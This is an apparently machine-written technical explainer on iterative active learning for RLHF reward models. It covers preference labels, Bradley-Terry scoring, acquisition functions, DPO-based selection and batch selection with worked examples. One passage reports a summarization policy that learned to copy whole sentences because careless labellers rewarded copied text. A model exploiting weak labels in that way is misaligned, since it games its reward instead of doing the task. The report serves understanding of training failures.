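# Iterative active learning for reward models: the cycle of training, acquiring, labelling and retraining

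## Reward models, preference labels and the annotation budget

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers train it on human judgements and then use its scores to train a language model. Collecting these judgements takes money and time, so it matters which ones a developer buys. In iterative active learning, the developer buys them in rounds. Before each round, the developer uses the current reward model to help pick the comparisons people will judge, then trains it on their answers.

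People could in principle score every response used in training, but there are too many. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of the language model GPT-2 on 2 million responses, each of which needed a score. For their largest runs, they bought 60,000 human choices, fitted a reward model to them, and used that model to produce the 2 million scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and in RLHF the scores come from a model of what people chose. The language model that writes the responses is called the policy.

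A preference label records a labeller's choice between two responses, and the annotation budget is counted in these labels. Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers to score responses out of ten, but good labellers used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the policy changed. Asking for a choice between two responses avoids most of these problems.

### From choices to scores

A label records which response won, and training has to turn many such records into scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe as the prevalent approach. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The model then gives the probability that a person picks A:

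p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.

Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for one label is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the response the person chose, and the total loss is the sum over all labels. The table gives the loss for one label at a few score gaps.

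| r(A) − r(B) | p(A preferred) | Loss if the person picks A | Loss if the person picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Differentiating the loss with respect to the score gap gives a correction of size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the label. At a gap of 1, a label that agrees with the model's prediction pushes the scores apart with strength 0.27, while one that contradicts it pushes them together with strength 0.73. At a gap of 3, the agreeing label has a strength of only 0.05, and the model assigns it a probability of 95%. Most of the money spent on comparisons the model already predicts confidently therefore does little to improve it. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, liken such comparisons to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner,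 which reveals little about how good either player is.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged. Scores of 102 and 101 predict the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. If every comparison pairs two responses to the same prompt, one could even add a different constant for each prompt without changing any prediction. We therefore cannot tell from the labels alone whether a response scoring 5 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 3 on another. Shen and colleagues also let annotators compare responses across prompts, so those constants can no longer be chosen independently, and they report that this makes labelling noticeably more efficient. Developers usually fix the free constant by convention. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from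 the original language model.

Stretching the scores, however, does change the predictions. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how consistently people should prefer the higher-scoring response, so doubling a gap of 1 raises the predicted probability from 73% to 88%. Very large gaps imply implausible consistency. At a gap of 10, fewer than one person in 20,000 would pick the worse response, but people misread and misclick more often than that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) therefore assumes that 10% of answers are random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap.

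### Why labels are the scarce input

The only cost estimate in this early work suggests that labels may not be the bottleneck. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, and concluded that further savings on labels were already hitting diminishing returns.

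Text requires a different cost calculation because a labeller who compares summaries has to read both the article and the summaries before choosing. Ziegler and colleagues therefore showed four responses at a time, so that labellers read the prompt once for several candidates. Their 60,000 "labels" are choices of the best of four. Each implies three pairwise results, so the count does not convert directly into the preference labels defined above. The count also leaves out part of the cost, because the labelling company used test questions to find reliable workers and discarded the work of those who failed. Ziegler and colleagues say this overhead can easily exceed the cost of the labels themselves on a short run.

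Each label also provides little information and is noisy. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, which Kaufmann and colleagues list as the main drawback of using comparisons instead of richer feedback. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers choose among four texts, so random choices would agree 25% of the time. Pairs of hired labellers agreed 38% of the time on which text was most positive in tone and 46% of the time on summaries, and even the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. A developer therefore has to buy several labels to learn what one perfectly reliable label would have shown.

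### Passive and active collection, and the budget

In passive collection, the developer draws comparisons at random and sends them out for labelling. In active collection, the developer uses the current reward model to help choose the comparisons, with an acquisition function that scores each unlabelled one by how useful its label is expected to be.

Four quantities describe how a developer spends the money. The annotation budget B is the total number of preference labels. The seed set, of size s, holds the first labels, which the developer usually picks at random because there is no trained model yet to consult. Each later round buys an acquisition batch of b comparisons, and there are R rounds. If all batches have the same size,

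B = s + R·b

With a budget of 10,000 labels and a seed set of 1,000, batches of 3,000 leave room for 3 rounds, batches of 1,000 for 9, and batches of 100 for 90. Smaller batches let earlier answers inform more of the later choices, because an answer can't affect which other comparisons are selected for its own batch. They also require more training runs and more waiting for annotators. In passive collection, the seed set uses the whole budget and the number of rounds, R, is zero.

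Published procedures fit this notation fairly well. The algorithm of Shen and colleagues takes an initial labelled set, a cap on the labels per round and a number of rounds, which correspond to s, b and R. The size of the seed set varies a good deal. Christiano and colleagues took 175 of 700 comparisons from an untrained agent in their simulated robotics tasks, and 500 of 5,500 in Atari.

Whether the reward model selects the comparisons is separate from which policy wrote the responses. A developer can sample responses from the newest policy and still pick comparisons among them at random. The two choices are easy to confuse because the experiments that started this line of work changed both.

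### Where the cycle comes from

Active learning is older than language models. Burr Settles's 2009 survey is still the standard citation for it, including in recent work on reward models. In pool-based active learning, the learner starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples that cost almost nothing, scores them, buys labels for the most promising, retrains and repeats. The method was developed for classifiers, where the examples do not change while the learner works through them.

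Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once. An agent practised a task to maximise the predicted reward, the system picked pairs of clips from that practice for people to compare, and it kept training the reward model on their answers. To pick the pairs, the system drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those on which three separately trained reward models disagreed most. With 700 human labels, the agents did nearly as well across eight simulated robotics tasks as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

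They then removed parts of the system one at a time. When all the labels came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and volleys went on indefinitely. Replacing the disagreement rule with random selection did not consistently make results worse, and on some tasks it improved them. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for collecting labels throughout training than for using a model to choose them.

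Ziegler and colleagues applied continuous collection to language tasks. They trained the reward model before policy training began and retrained it 19 times during policy training, each time on all the labels collected so far. Labellers judged fresh samples from the changing policy, but the comparisons were not selected for informativeness. Continuous collection seemed to help with summarization. On both datasets, labellers preferred the resulting model about 65% of the time over one trained on labels for the original model's outputs. Training runs varied a lot, but repeating them with human labellers to measure the variation was too expensive. Continuous collection made no difference on two simpler tasks, which asked for a positive tone or vivid description.

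The continuous set-up worked poorly in practice. Labelling, reward-model training and policy training ran as one system, so a bug in any part stopped everything, and the researchers often had to take a part out of the loop to debug it. Quality control suffered most, because by the time the labelling company had identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. Some labellers seem to have judged summaries mainly by checking for copied text, which is quick. The resulting policy copied whole sentences 98% of the time on news articles, and labellers preferred its output to summaries written by people. The researchers did not catch the problem in time, which they partly blame on the continuous set-up.

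They recommended batched collection as "the right middle ground between offline and online data collection". In this approach, researchers collect a batch of labels, train the reward model and freeze it, train the policy against it, then sample the next batch from the new policy. They did not say how large a batch should be. They argued that a batch can take as long as it needs, which leaves time to check the labels, and that each component can be tested on its own. They also pointed out that any existing active learning method for choosing batches would apply, because the labels are used only to train the reward model, by ordinary supervised learning. They left that combination for others to try.

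### Simulated annotators

Most of the experiments that have since tried it replace human annotators with simulated ones. A simulated annotator is a larger reward model or language model, or sometimes a known scoring rule, that answers the comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that so many studies may simulate feedback because collecting it from people brings difficulties such as delays, unreliable answers and the need for a suitable interface.

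Active learning adds another reason to use simulated labels. A fixed dataset has labels only for the comparisons already in it, but an acquisition function may select one that nobody has labelled, and two competing functions will select different ones. When the policy changes as well, each method under test produces its own responses, which need their own labels. A simulator can label all of these, however many times the researcher repeats the run. Christiano and colleagues averaged their simulated results over three or five runs, but could show only a single run with real people.

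Simulated annotators differ in how they treat close calls, which matters more for active learning than for most other uses. The one Christiano and colleagues used always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, so it answers correctly even when two scores differ by only 0.01. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) instead draws each answer at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so the answer to the same question is correct 50.25% of the time. An acquisition function that selects near-ties will look far better with the first simulator than with the second.

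Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulate the annotator with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. They deliberately made it much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models in the experiment. Human preferences may well be more complex than anything the learner can represent, so results are more likely to carry over if the simulated preferences are too. This is a sensible precaution, but it closes only part of the gap between the simulator and people. The simulated choices exactly follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learning reward model also assumes, and human choices may not. The same simulator also evaluates the final policies, so any quirk in its preferences would be counted as quality.

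Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with simulated ones. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated labels to equally efficient, and on Atari they often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. The exception was one robotics task where human labels did better, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour a robot that stood upright, which was a useful hint. These results come from single human runs on short video clips, so the ratio may not hold for text, but they give some reason to treat the label count from a simulated experiment as a lower bound on the number of human labels needed.

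## One cycle, step by step

Every round of active learning repeats the same steps. In the pseudocode below, as in the budget formula, s is the number of labels in the seed set, b is the number added per round and B is the total. D is the set of labels collected so far.

```
D ← labels for s randomly chosen comparisons           (1) seed set
train the reward model on D
repeat
    P ← pairs of responses to a sample of prompts      (2) candidate generation
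    for each pair in P:
        u ← predicted preference and its uncertainty   (3) uncertainty estimate
        a ← acquisition function applied to u          (4) scoring
    Q ← the b pairs with the highest a                 (5) selection
    L ← annotators' choices on Q                       (6) labelling
    D ← D ∪ L                                          (7) adding to the data
    update the reward model on D                       (8) model update
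until D holds B labels or another rule applies         (9) check for stopping
return the reward model and D
```

| Step | Takes in | Puts out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Seed set | Random comparisons | s labels and a first reward model | s labels and a training run |
| 2. Candidate generation | Prompts and one or more language models | The candidate pool | Writing every response |
| 3. Uncertainty estimate | The pool and the reward model | A prediction and its uncertainty for each pair | Running the reward model on every response |
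| 4. Scoring | Predictions and uncertainties | One number per pair | Almost nothing |
| 5. Selection | Scores | An acquisition batch of b pairs | Almost nothing for a simple ranking |
| 6. Labelling | The batch | b labels | Annotators' pay and waiting time |
| 7. Adding to the data | New and old labels | A larger D | Almost nothing |
| 8. Model update | D and the current reward model | A new reward model | A training run |
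| 9. Check for stopping | The label count, sometimes test results | Another round or the final model | Nothing, or some labels kept for testing |

Candidate generation can take much of the computing time, because a language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas a reward model can score the finished text in a single pass. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses, since k responses to a prompt give k(k − 1)/2 pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collects responses to each prompt from 30 language models, which gives 435 possible pairs per prompt, and labels only one of them.

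A single reward model outputs a probability but no measure of how reliable that probability is. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models and compare their predictions. Training several full-size models takes a lot of compute, so Melikidze and colleagues keep one large network fixed and train several small networks on top of it. The large network processes each response once, and each small network turns the result into a score. The mean of these scores serves as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

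The simplest selection rule takes the b highest-scoring pairs, but it can fill a batch with near-duplicates. Some methods therefore choose the batch as a whole, for example by using Fisher information, which measures how precisely the labels would determine the model's parameters.

Most systems keep every label they collect. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) instead describes a fixed-size store that drops its oldest labels when it is full. This stops the model from overfitting to stale data but discards labels that have been paid for. Each update can start from the original weights or, in a warm start, from the previous round's weights. The loop in *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) ends after a preset number of rounds or when the budget runs out. Other stopping rules track the model's progress and can end the loop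 sooner.

### Entropy and disagreement

Predictive entropy measures how unpredictable a label is. If p is the probability that the annotator picks the first response, then

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.69. It falls to 0.33 at p = 0.9 and to 0 at p = 1. If the predicted probability is right, H is also the expected loss on that label. With an ensemble, H is the entropy of the models' mean probability.

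Ensemble disagreement measures how far apart the models' predictions are. For K models with probabilities p₁ to p_K and mean m, a simple version is the variance:

V = [(p₁ − m)² + … + (p_K − m)²] / K

Suppose three reward models predict how people will choose on two pairs of responses.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
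| Entropy of the mean | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Disagreement (variance) | 0 | 0.107 |
| Mean of the three entropies | 0.693 | 0.448 |

Entropy is the same for both pairs because it depends only on the mean. Selecting by disagreement gives pair B, whose variance is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16)/3 = 0.107.

The last row shows a difference between the pairs that the entropy of the mean does not reveal. On pair A, each model predicts an even split, so averaging them adds no uncertainty. On pair B, two of the models are fairly confident but in opposite directions, and the entropy of the mean exceeds the mean of the entropies by 0.245. This excess comes entirely from the conflict between the models, so it can replace the variance as a measure of disagreement.

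Entropy can also rank pairs in the wrong order. Take a third pair with predictions of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Its mean is 0.63 and its entropy is 0.66, so entropy ranks it below pair A. But the models' predictions for this pair differ, with a variance of 0.062, while their predictions for pair A are identical.

### Split opinion and missing knowledge

Pair A might consist of two equally good jokes. If a hundred people compared them, about fifty would choose each, and a perfect reward model would still predict 50%. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more labels don't reduce it. Pair B might consist of two answers to a tax question, one of which contains an error that the models haven't learned to recognise. Ninety-five people in a hundred might choose the correct answer. The models' uncertainty about Pair B is epistemic, which means it comes from missing knowledge that labels can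 supply.

A label for pair A still changes the reward model. At a score gap of 0, any label pushes the scores apart with strength 0.5. But if opinion is evenly split, the next label is as likely to reverse that change as to add to it, so the labels the developer pays for produce no change on average. Buying labels for the highest-entropy pairs can therefore spend much of a budget on pairs where opinion is almost evenly split.

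Disagreement between models is a better guide to missing knowledge, but an imperfect one. Models trained on the same labels can make the same mistake and so agree on a wrong answer. Small networks built on the same large network are especially prone to this, because none of them can use information the large network failed to capture. Models can also disagree by chance about a pair on which people are split.

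One test with human labels gives little support to disagreement as a selection rule. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) covers simulated control tasks. Most of its labels come from a program that always prefers the behaviour with the higher total reward, so they never conflict. When crowdworkers supplied the labels instead, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection. None of them predicted the human choices well with either kind of selection, so the cause may be the models or the labels rather than the selection rule.

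### Three forms of the cycle

The pseudocode doesn't specify which language model writes the candidates, or whether that model changes between rounds. Published systems differ on both points.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, only the reward model changes, while the 30 language models that write the responses stay fixed. Every prompt gets one label, so the reward model determines which two responses to compare but not which prompts to include. A large language model labels the pairs in place of human annotators. The result is a dataset that developers can use to train other models. Melikidze and colleagues report results as good as or better than those from non-adaptive methods, with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data.

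The selection rules that worked best in their experiments favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. One of them, DeltaUCB, gives each response a range around its mean score and picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one range and the bottom of the other. It therefore favours uncertain scores as well as a difference in quality. Two responses scoring 2 ± 1 and 0 ± 1 have a gap of 3 − (−1) = 4, while two scoring 1 ± 0.2 and 0 ± 0.2 have a gap of only 1.2 − (−0.2) = 1.4.

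This is surprising, because a label that the reward model already predicts confidently does little to correct it. Part of the explanation may be that the same labels are also used to train language models directly. Melikidze and colleagues build on an earlier hypothesis that the difference in quality between two responses matters more in such training than how good either one is. But they also report gains on tests of reward models, and the hypothesis doesn't obviously explain those.

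In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues and of Ziegler and colleagues, each updated reward model trains the policy, and the new policy writes the next candidates, so the new labels cover the kind of response the reward model currently has to score. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that keeping the reward model and policy separate also lets the policy learn from unlabelled responses. The policy doesn't have to wait for annotators either. The drawback for active learning is that the candidate pool keeps shifting, so a reward model that predicts this round's comparisons well may do worse on the next round's.

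The remaining form has no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains the language model on the preference labels themselves. It treats the change in a response's probability as its reward:

r(x, y) = β ln [p(y given x) / p₀(y given x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, p the language model in training and p₀ the same model before training. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps p close to p₀. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises the same loss as before. If β = 0.2 and training has made response A about 148 times as probable as it was but left the probability of response B unchanged, the reward gap is 0.2 × ln 148 ≈ 1, and the model predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time.

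### Active learning with direct preference optimisation

The first algorithm in this line to attract much follow-up came from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. It has no seed set. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a large random sample of prompts.
2. Have the current language model write two responses to each.
3. Score the pairs and select the best 128.
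4. Ask GPT-4 which response in each selected pair is better.
5. Add these labels to the earlier ones, reset the language model to its original weights, and train it on all of them.

They tried two scores. One is the entropy of the language model, which measures how varied its possible responses to a prompt are. This differs from the predictive entropy of a label, because a prompt can score highly even if everyone would agree on which of two responses is better. The other, which they call preference certainty, is the size of the reward gap between the two responses. Selecting by certainty picks the pairs on which the model predicts the preference most confidently, which is the opposite of choosing by uncertainty.

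They argue that a confident prediction, if wrong, produces a large correction. Under the gradient formula, a model that gives its favoured response a probability of 95% makes a correction of strength 0.95 when it is wrong, but only 0.05 when it is right. A pair at 50% produces 0.5 either way. The confident pair therefore has the larger average correction only if the model is wrong on more than half of such pairs, and the same threshold applies at any confidence level above 50%. Muldrew and colleagues found that their rule selected many pairs on which the model was confidently wrong. The rule may also have helped for other reasons. For example, two responses with very different rewards may differ more clearly in quality, which would make GPT-4's label more reliable.

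They tested the method with language models of about 0.8 billion parameters, which completed film reviews in a positive tone and summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 also judged the results. The table gives the percentage of reviews it preferred to the original model's and the percentage of summaries it preferred to human-written ones, averaged over nine runs.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Certainty | Both |
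|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Reviews | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Reviews | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries | 128 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Summaries | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| Summaries | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Entropy alone made little difference. Certainty helped most on reviews at 256 labels, where it scored 82% against 76% for random selection. By linear interpolation, random selection would need about 450 labels to reach 82%, and about 700 to match 512 labels chosen by certainty, so the relative saving shrinks as the dataset grows. On summaries, certainty's advantage was within the noise at 256 labels and reached four points only at 512. Muldrew and colleagues recommended certainty on its own, because adding entropy made the method more complicated without helping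 consistently.

The gains have not held up well on newer models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using a version that selects prompts by entropy and then pairs by certainty. It found no consistent advantage over random selection. On a task about avoiding harmful answers, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection had the higher win rate for all three models tested. For Qwen3-1.7B, the win rates were 85% with random selection and 66% with active selection. Active selection also made each cycle of collection and training take 20.2 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9.

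Active selection did largely prevent one problem seen with random selection. When trained with some of the weaker judges, Gemma-2B, a small model, sometimes lost much of its general ability, as measured by standard tests. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce the variation between runs in such fragile cases. Their study isn't an exact replication, since they kept training the same model instead of resetting it each round, and they tested only one active method. Still, it makes the 2024 results weak grounds for expecting a gain from this method today.

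Later work keeps the same loop but changes parts of it. *ActiveDPO* (Lin et al., 2026) derives a new selection rule that uses the language model as the reward model, and reports better results than existing methods. *CoAct* (2026) supplements the pairs labelled by annotators with pairs labelled by the language model, so the training data can grow faster than the annotation budget.

### Repeating and selecting are separate choices

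Muldrew and colleagues' random baseline also ran in rounds, with the newest model writing the responses each time. It differed from the active method only in how it picked the pairs to label. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of selecting pairs when labels are collected in rounds. Measuring the benefit of the rounds themselves would require another baseline that collects all its labels at the start.

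A developer can repeat the cycle without selecting which prompts to label. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes two rounds of DPO on fresh responses from the newest model. For each prompt, the model generated 16 responses, and a reward model supplied the preferences used to form a pair from them. The procedure did not search for the prompts whose labels would be most informative.

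One can also select data without repeating the cycle. *Less is More* (2025) chooses a training subset from a dataset that is already fully labelled. Training on the subset takes less computation and produced a better language model than training on the full dataset, but it doesn't reduce annotation costs because the labels already exist. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) has one version that selects from the language model's new responses and another that selects from an existing dataset.

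If a method that both repeats the cycle and selects what to label beats one that does neither, the gain could come entirely from the fresher responses rather than from selection.

### The first round

An acquisition function depends on a model that has learned something about people's preferences, and no such model exists at the start. *ActiveLLM* (2024), a paper on text classification, describes early selections as random or worse. They can be worse than random because a badly informed score may repeatedly favour one unusual kind of example, while random selection at least draws from the whole pool.

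Muldrew and colleagues' selection rule can't distinguish between pairs in the first round. The language model is still identical to the original, so the ratio p/p₀ is 1 for every response, its logarithm is 0, and every pair has a certainty score of zero. In effect, the first batch is a random seed set. Consistent with this, all four strategies were within two points of one another after 128 labels. The reward models in *ActiveUltraFeedback* also start without labels, so their initial disagreement can't reflect anything learned from preferences.

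A random seed set avoids this problem. A larger one gives the first selection a better model to work with, but leaves less of the budget for selection. *ActiveLLM* instead used GPT-4 to choose the first 50 examples for a sentiment task. A conventional active learning method then did better from this start than from its usual one, until its performance levelled off at about 100 examples. This suggests outside knowledge can help at the beginning, though classifying sentiment is simpler than judging which of two long answers people will prefer.

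### Candidates that nobody labels

Selecting from a large pool means generating responses that the developer never uses. Muldrew and colleagues' certainty method generated two responses to each of 2,048 summarization prompts and selected 128 pairs for labelling, so 94% of the responses were discarded. The version that combined certainty with entropy started from 8,192 prompts and sampled eight responses to each prompt to estimate its entropy. That comes to about 65,000 responses per round, or 512 for every label.

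This may be acceptable when labels come from highly paid experts. When labels are cheap, generating responses can cost more than the labels it saves. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DOTA, a method that chooses prompts without first generating responses for all of them. DOTA starts by generating responses for a random 3% of the prompts. It uses these to adjust an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers, so that prompts leading to similar comparisons get similar lists. It then groups all the prompts into clusters, about 125 for one of the datasets.

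DOTA samples a few prompts from a cluster, has the language model write responses, and obtains a preference for each pair. It scores the pair by

ln p(rejected response) − ln p(preferred response)

This is large when the language model was more likely to write the response that lost. The average over a cluster indicates how much the model still has to learn there. DOTA adds a bonus to this average for clusters it has rarely visited, then samples next from the cluster with the highest total. It stops when it has covered 30% of the prompts and trains the language model on all the pairs it has generated. It runs this process three times.

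The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. An EFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. One score is the average over tasks with objective answers, and the other is the average over open-ended tasks.

| Method | Computing (EFLOPs) | Objective tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% of prompts | 5.82 | 39.25 | 57.21 |
| DOTA, prompts chosen before generation | 5.97 | 42.79 | 61.88 |
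| Generate for all prompts, keep the top 30% of pairs | 10.80 | 42.74 | 61.77 |
| Generate for all prompts, train on all pairs | 19.80 | 42.43 | 61.95 |

Choosing prompts first gave nearly the same quality as generating everything and keeping the best pairs, with 45% less computing. It used only 3% more computing than random selection. It's less clear how much of this result depends on adjusting the embedding model. In one comparison, DOTA without the adjustment scored the same as random selection to two decimal places on all three language models. In another, leaving out the adjustment lowered Llama's score on open-ended tasks by only 1.5 points, which was still well above its score with random selection.

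A reward model supplied all the preferences in these experiments, so the savings were in computation rather than human labelling. The difference between the two selection methods would be larger with human labellers, because the score depends on which response won, and ranking every pair in the pool would therefore require labelling every pair. DOTA needs labels only for the prompts it samples, because it uses their average to judge the rest of the cluster. This can fail, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, for prompts unlike any in the initial 3%, because the embedding model could not have learned what kind of comparisons they produce.

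## Choosing many comparisons at once

Suppose a reward model has not yet learned whether people prefer detailed answers to short ones. Pairs that contrast a detailed answer with a short one may then get the highest scores, and a developer who takes the top 500 could end up paying for 500 labels on nearly the same question. This happens because acquisition functions such as entropy and disagreement score each pair on its own, so the second pair of this kind scores as highly as the first. Scoring the batch as a whole accounts for the overlap, but the developer still has to choose every pair before the model can learn from any of the labels.

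### Fisher information and D-optimality

Statisticians have long studied how to choose a set of measurements together, and their methods are simplest to apply to a linear reward model. Such a model represents each response as a list of features φ and scores it with a weighted sum, w·φ, where the weights w are learned in training. For two responses A and B, let z = φ(A) − φ(B) be the difference in their features. The Bradley-Terry probability that a person picks A is then p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·z)).

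The Fisher information of a set of pairs is the matrix

F = Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ

where the sum runs over the pairs and zzᵀ is the table of products of the entries of z with one another. A pair therefore gives information only about features on which its two responses differ. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the label. It is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 when the model predicts the winner with 95% confidence. With enough labels, the inverse of F approximates the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, which describes how uncertain they still are.

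Responses that differ more give a larger z, but their label is usually more predictable. With a single feature of weight 1, z equals the score gap and the information is p(1 − p)z².

| Score gap | p | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

The most informative comparison here is one that the better response wins 92% of the time. This may partly explain why rules favouring large predicted differences did well in the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiments. With many features, however, two responses can differ widely in ways that cancel out, so that z is large but each response is equally likely to win.

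D-optimal selection chooses the batch that maximises the determinant of F. This minimises the volume of the region in which the true weights plausibly lie. A small batch may leave some features untested, which makes the determinant zero, so the Bayesian version adds a prior. Adding the identity matrix I to F amounts to assuming that each weight has mean 0 and variance 1 before any labelling.

Suppose responses have two features, detail and politeness, and the model is untrained, so p = 0.5 for every pair.

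| Pair | z (detail, politeness) | Information added | Score alone, det(I + F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail 1 | (2, 0) | 0.25 × 2² = 1 on detail | 2 |
| Detail 2 | (1.9, 0) | 0.25 × 1.9² = 0.90 on detail | 1.90 |
| Politeness | (0, 1.5) | 0.25 × 1.5² = 0.56 on politeness | 1.56 |

The matrix is diagonal in this example, so its determinant is the product of the detail entry and the politeness entry. The two highest-scoring pairs give a determinant of (1 + 1 + 0.90) × 1 = 2.90. Detail 1 and Politeness give (1 + 1) × (1 + 0.56) = 3.13. Even Detail 2 and Politeness, the two lowest-scoring pairs, give 2.97, which is higher than the result for the top two.

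### Building a batch one pair at a time

Finding the best batch outright means comparing every possible batch. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) point out in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 pairs from 200. Greedy joint selection instead builds the batch one pair at a time, always adding the pair that improves it most. Choosing b pairs from N candidates this way takes about b × N score calculations, or 10 million for a batch of 500 from 20,000.

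Each calculation is cheap for D-optimality. If M is the matrix I + F for the pairs already in the batch, adding a pair with difference z multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z

Detail 2 would multiply it by 1.90 if the batch were empty, but by only 1.45 once Detail 1 is in the batch. The factor for Politeness stays at 1.56, so greedy selection takes Detail 1 and then Politeness.

Greedy selection doesn't always find the best batch. For example, if three candidates have differences (1.5, 1.5), (2, 0) and (0, 2), greedy selection picks the first because it has the highest determinant alone, 2.13. Adding either of the others raises the determinant to 3.69, but those two together would give 4.

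By a standard theorem, the greedy batch achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible score if three conditions hold: an empty batch scores zero, adding a pair never lowers the score, and a pair never adds more to a larger batch than to a smaller one contained in it. Functions with the last property, diminishing returns, are called submodular. The logarithm of det(I + F) meets all three conditions. The determinant itself doesn't have diminishing returns, since Politeness adds 0.56 to it on its own and 1.13 after Detail 1. Greedy selection picks the same pairs with or without the logarithm, so the guarantee still applies to its batch, but only when the batch is scored by the logarithm. In the example where greedy selection missed the best batch, its score was ln 3.69 / ln 4, or 94%, of the best possible.

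The guarantee also takes the current model's features and probabilities as given. If they are wrong, the model can still learn little from a batch with a near-optimal score.

### BatchBALD

D-optimality needs a model that is linear in known features. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, proposed a joint score that needs only a collection of models that can disagree. They obtained the collection from one network by switching off random parts of it, a technique called dropout, but an ensemble would also work. For a single pair, the score is the excess entropy introduced earlier as a measure of disagreement, also known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). BatchBALD extends it to a set of labels y₁ to y_b:

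score = H(y₁, …, y_b) − mean over models of [H(y₁) + … + H(y_b)]

The first term is the joint entropy of all the answers. If two pairs test the same preference, the answer to one helps predict the answer to the other, so the joint entropy of the two answers is less than the sum of their separate entropies.

Pair B from the earlier example has probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A near-copy of B has the same probabilities, and a new pair, C, has 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. Scored individually, B and its copy each get 0.245 and C gets 0.173.

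| Batch | Sum of separate scores | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| B and its near-copy | 0.491 | 0.397 |
| B and C | 0.418 | 0.418 |

Once B is in the batch, a copy of B adds only 0.151, while C still adds its full 0.173. C is therefore the better choice, although it scores lower than the copy when each is scored alone.

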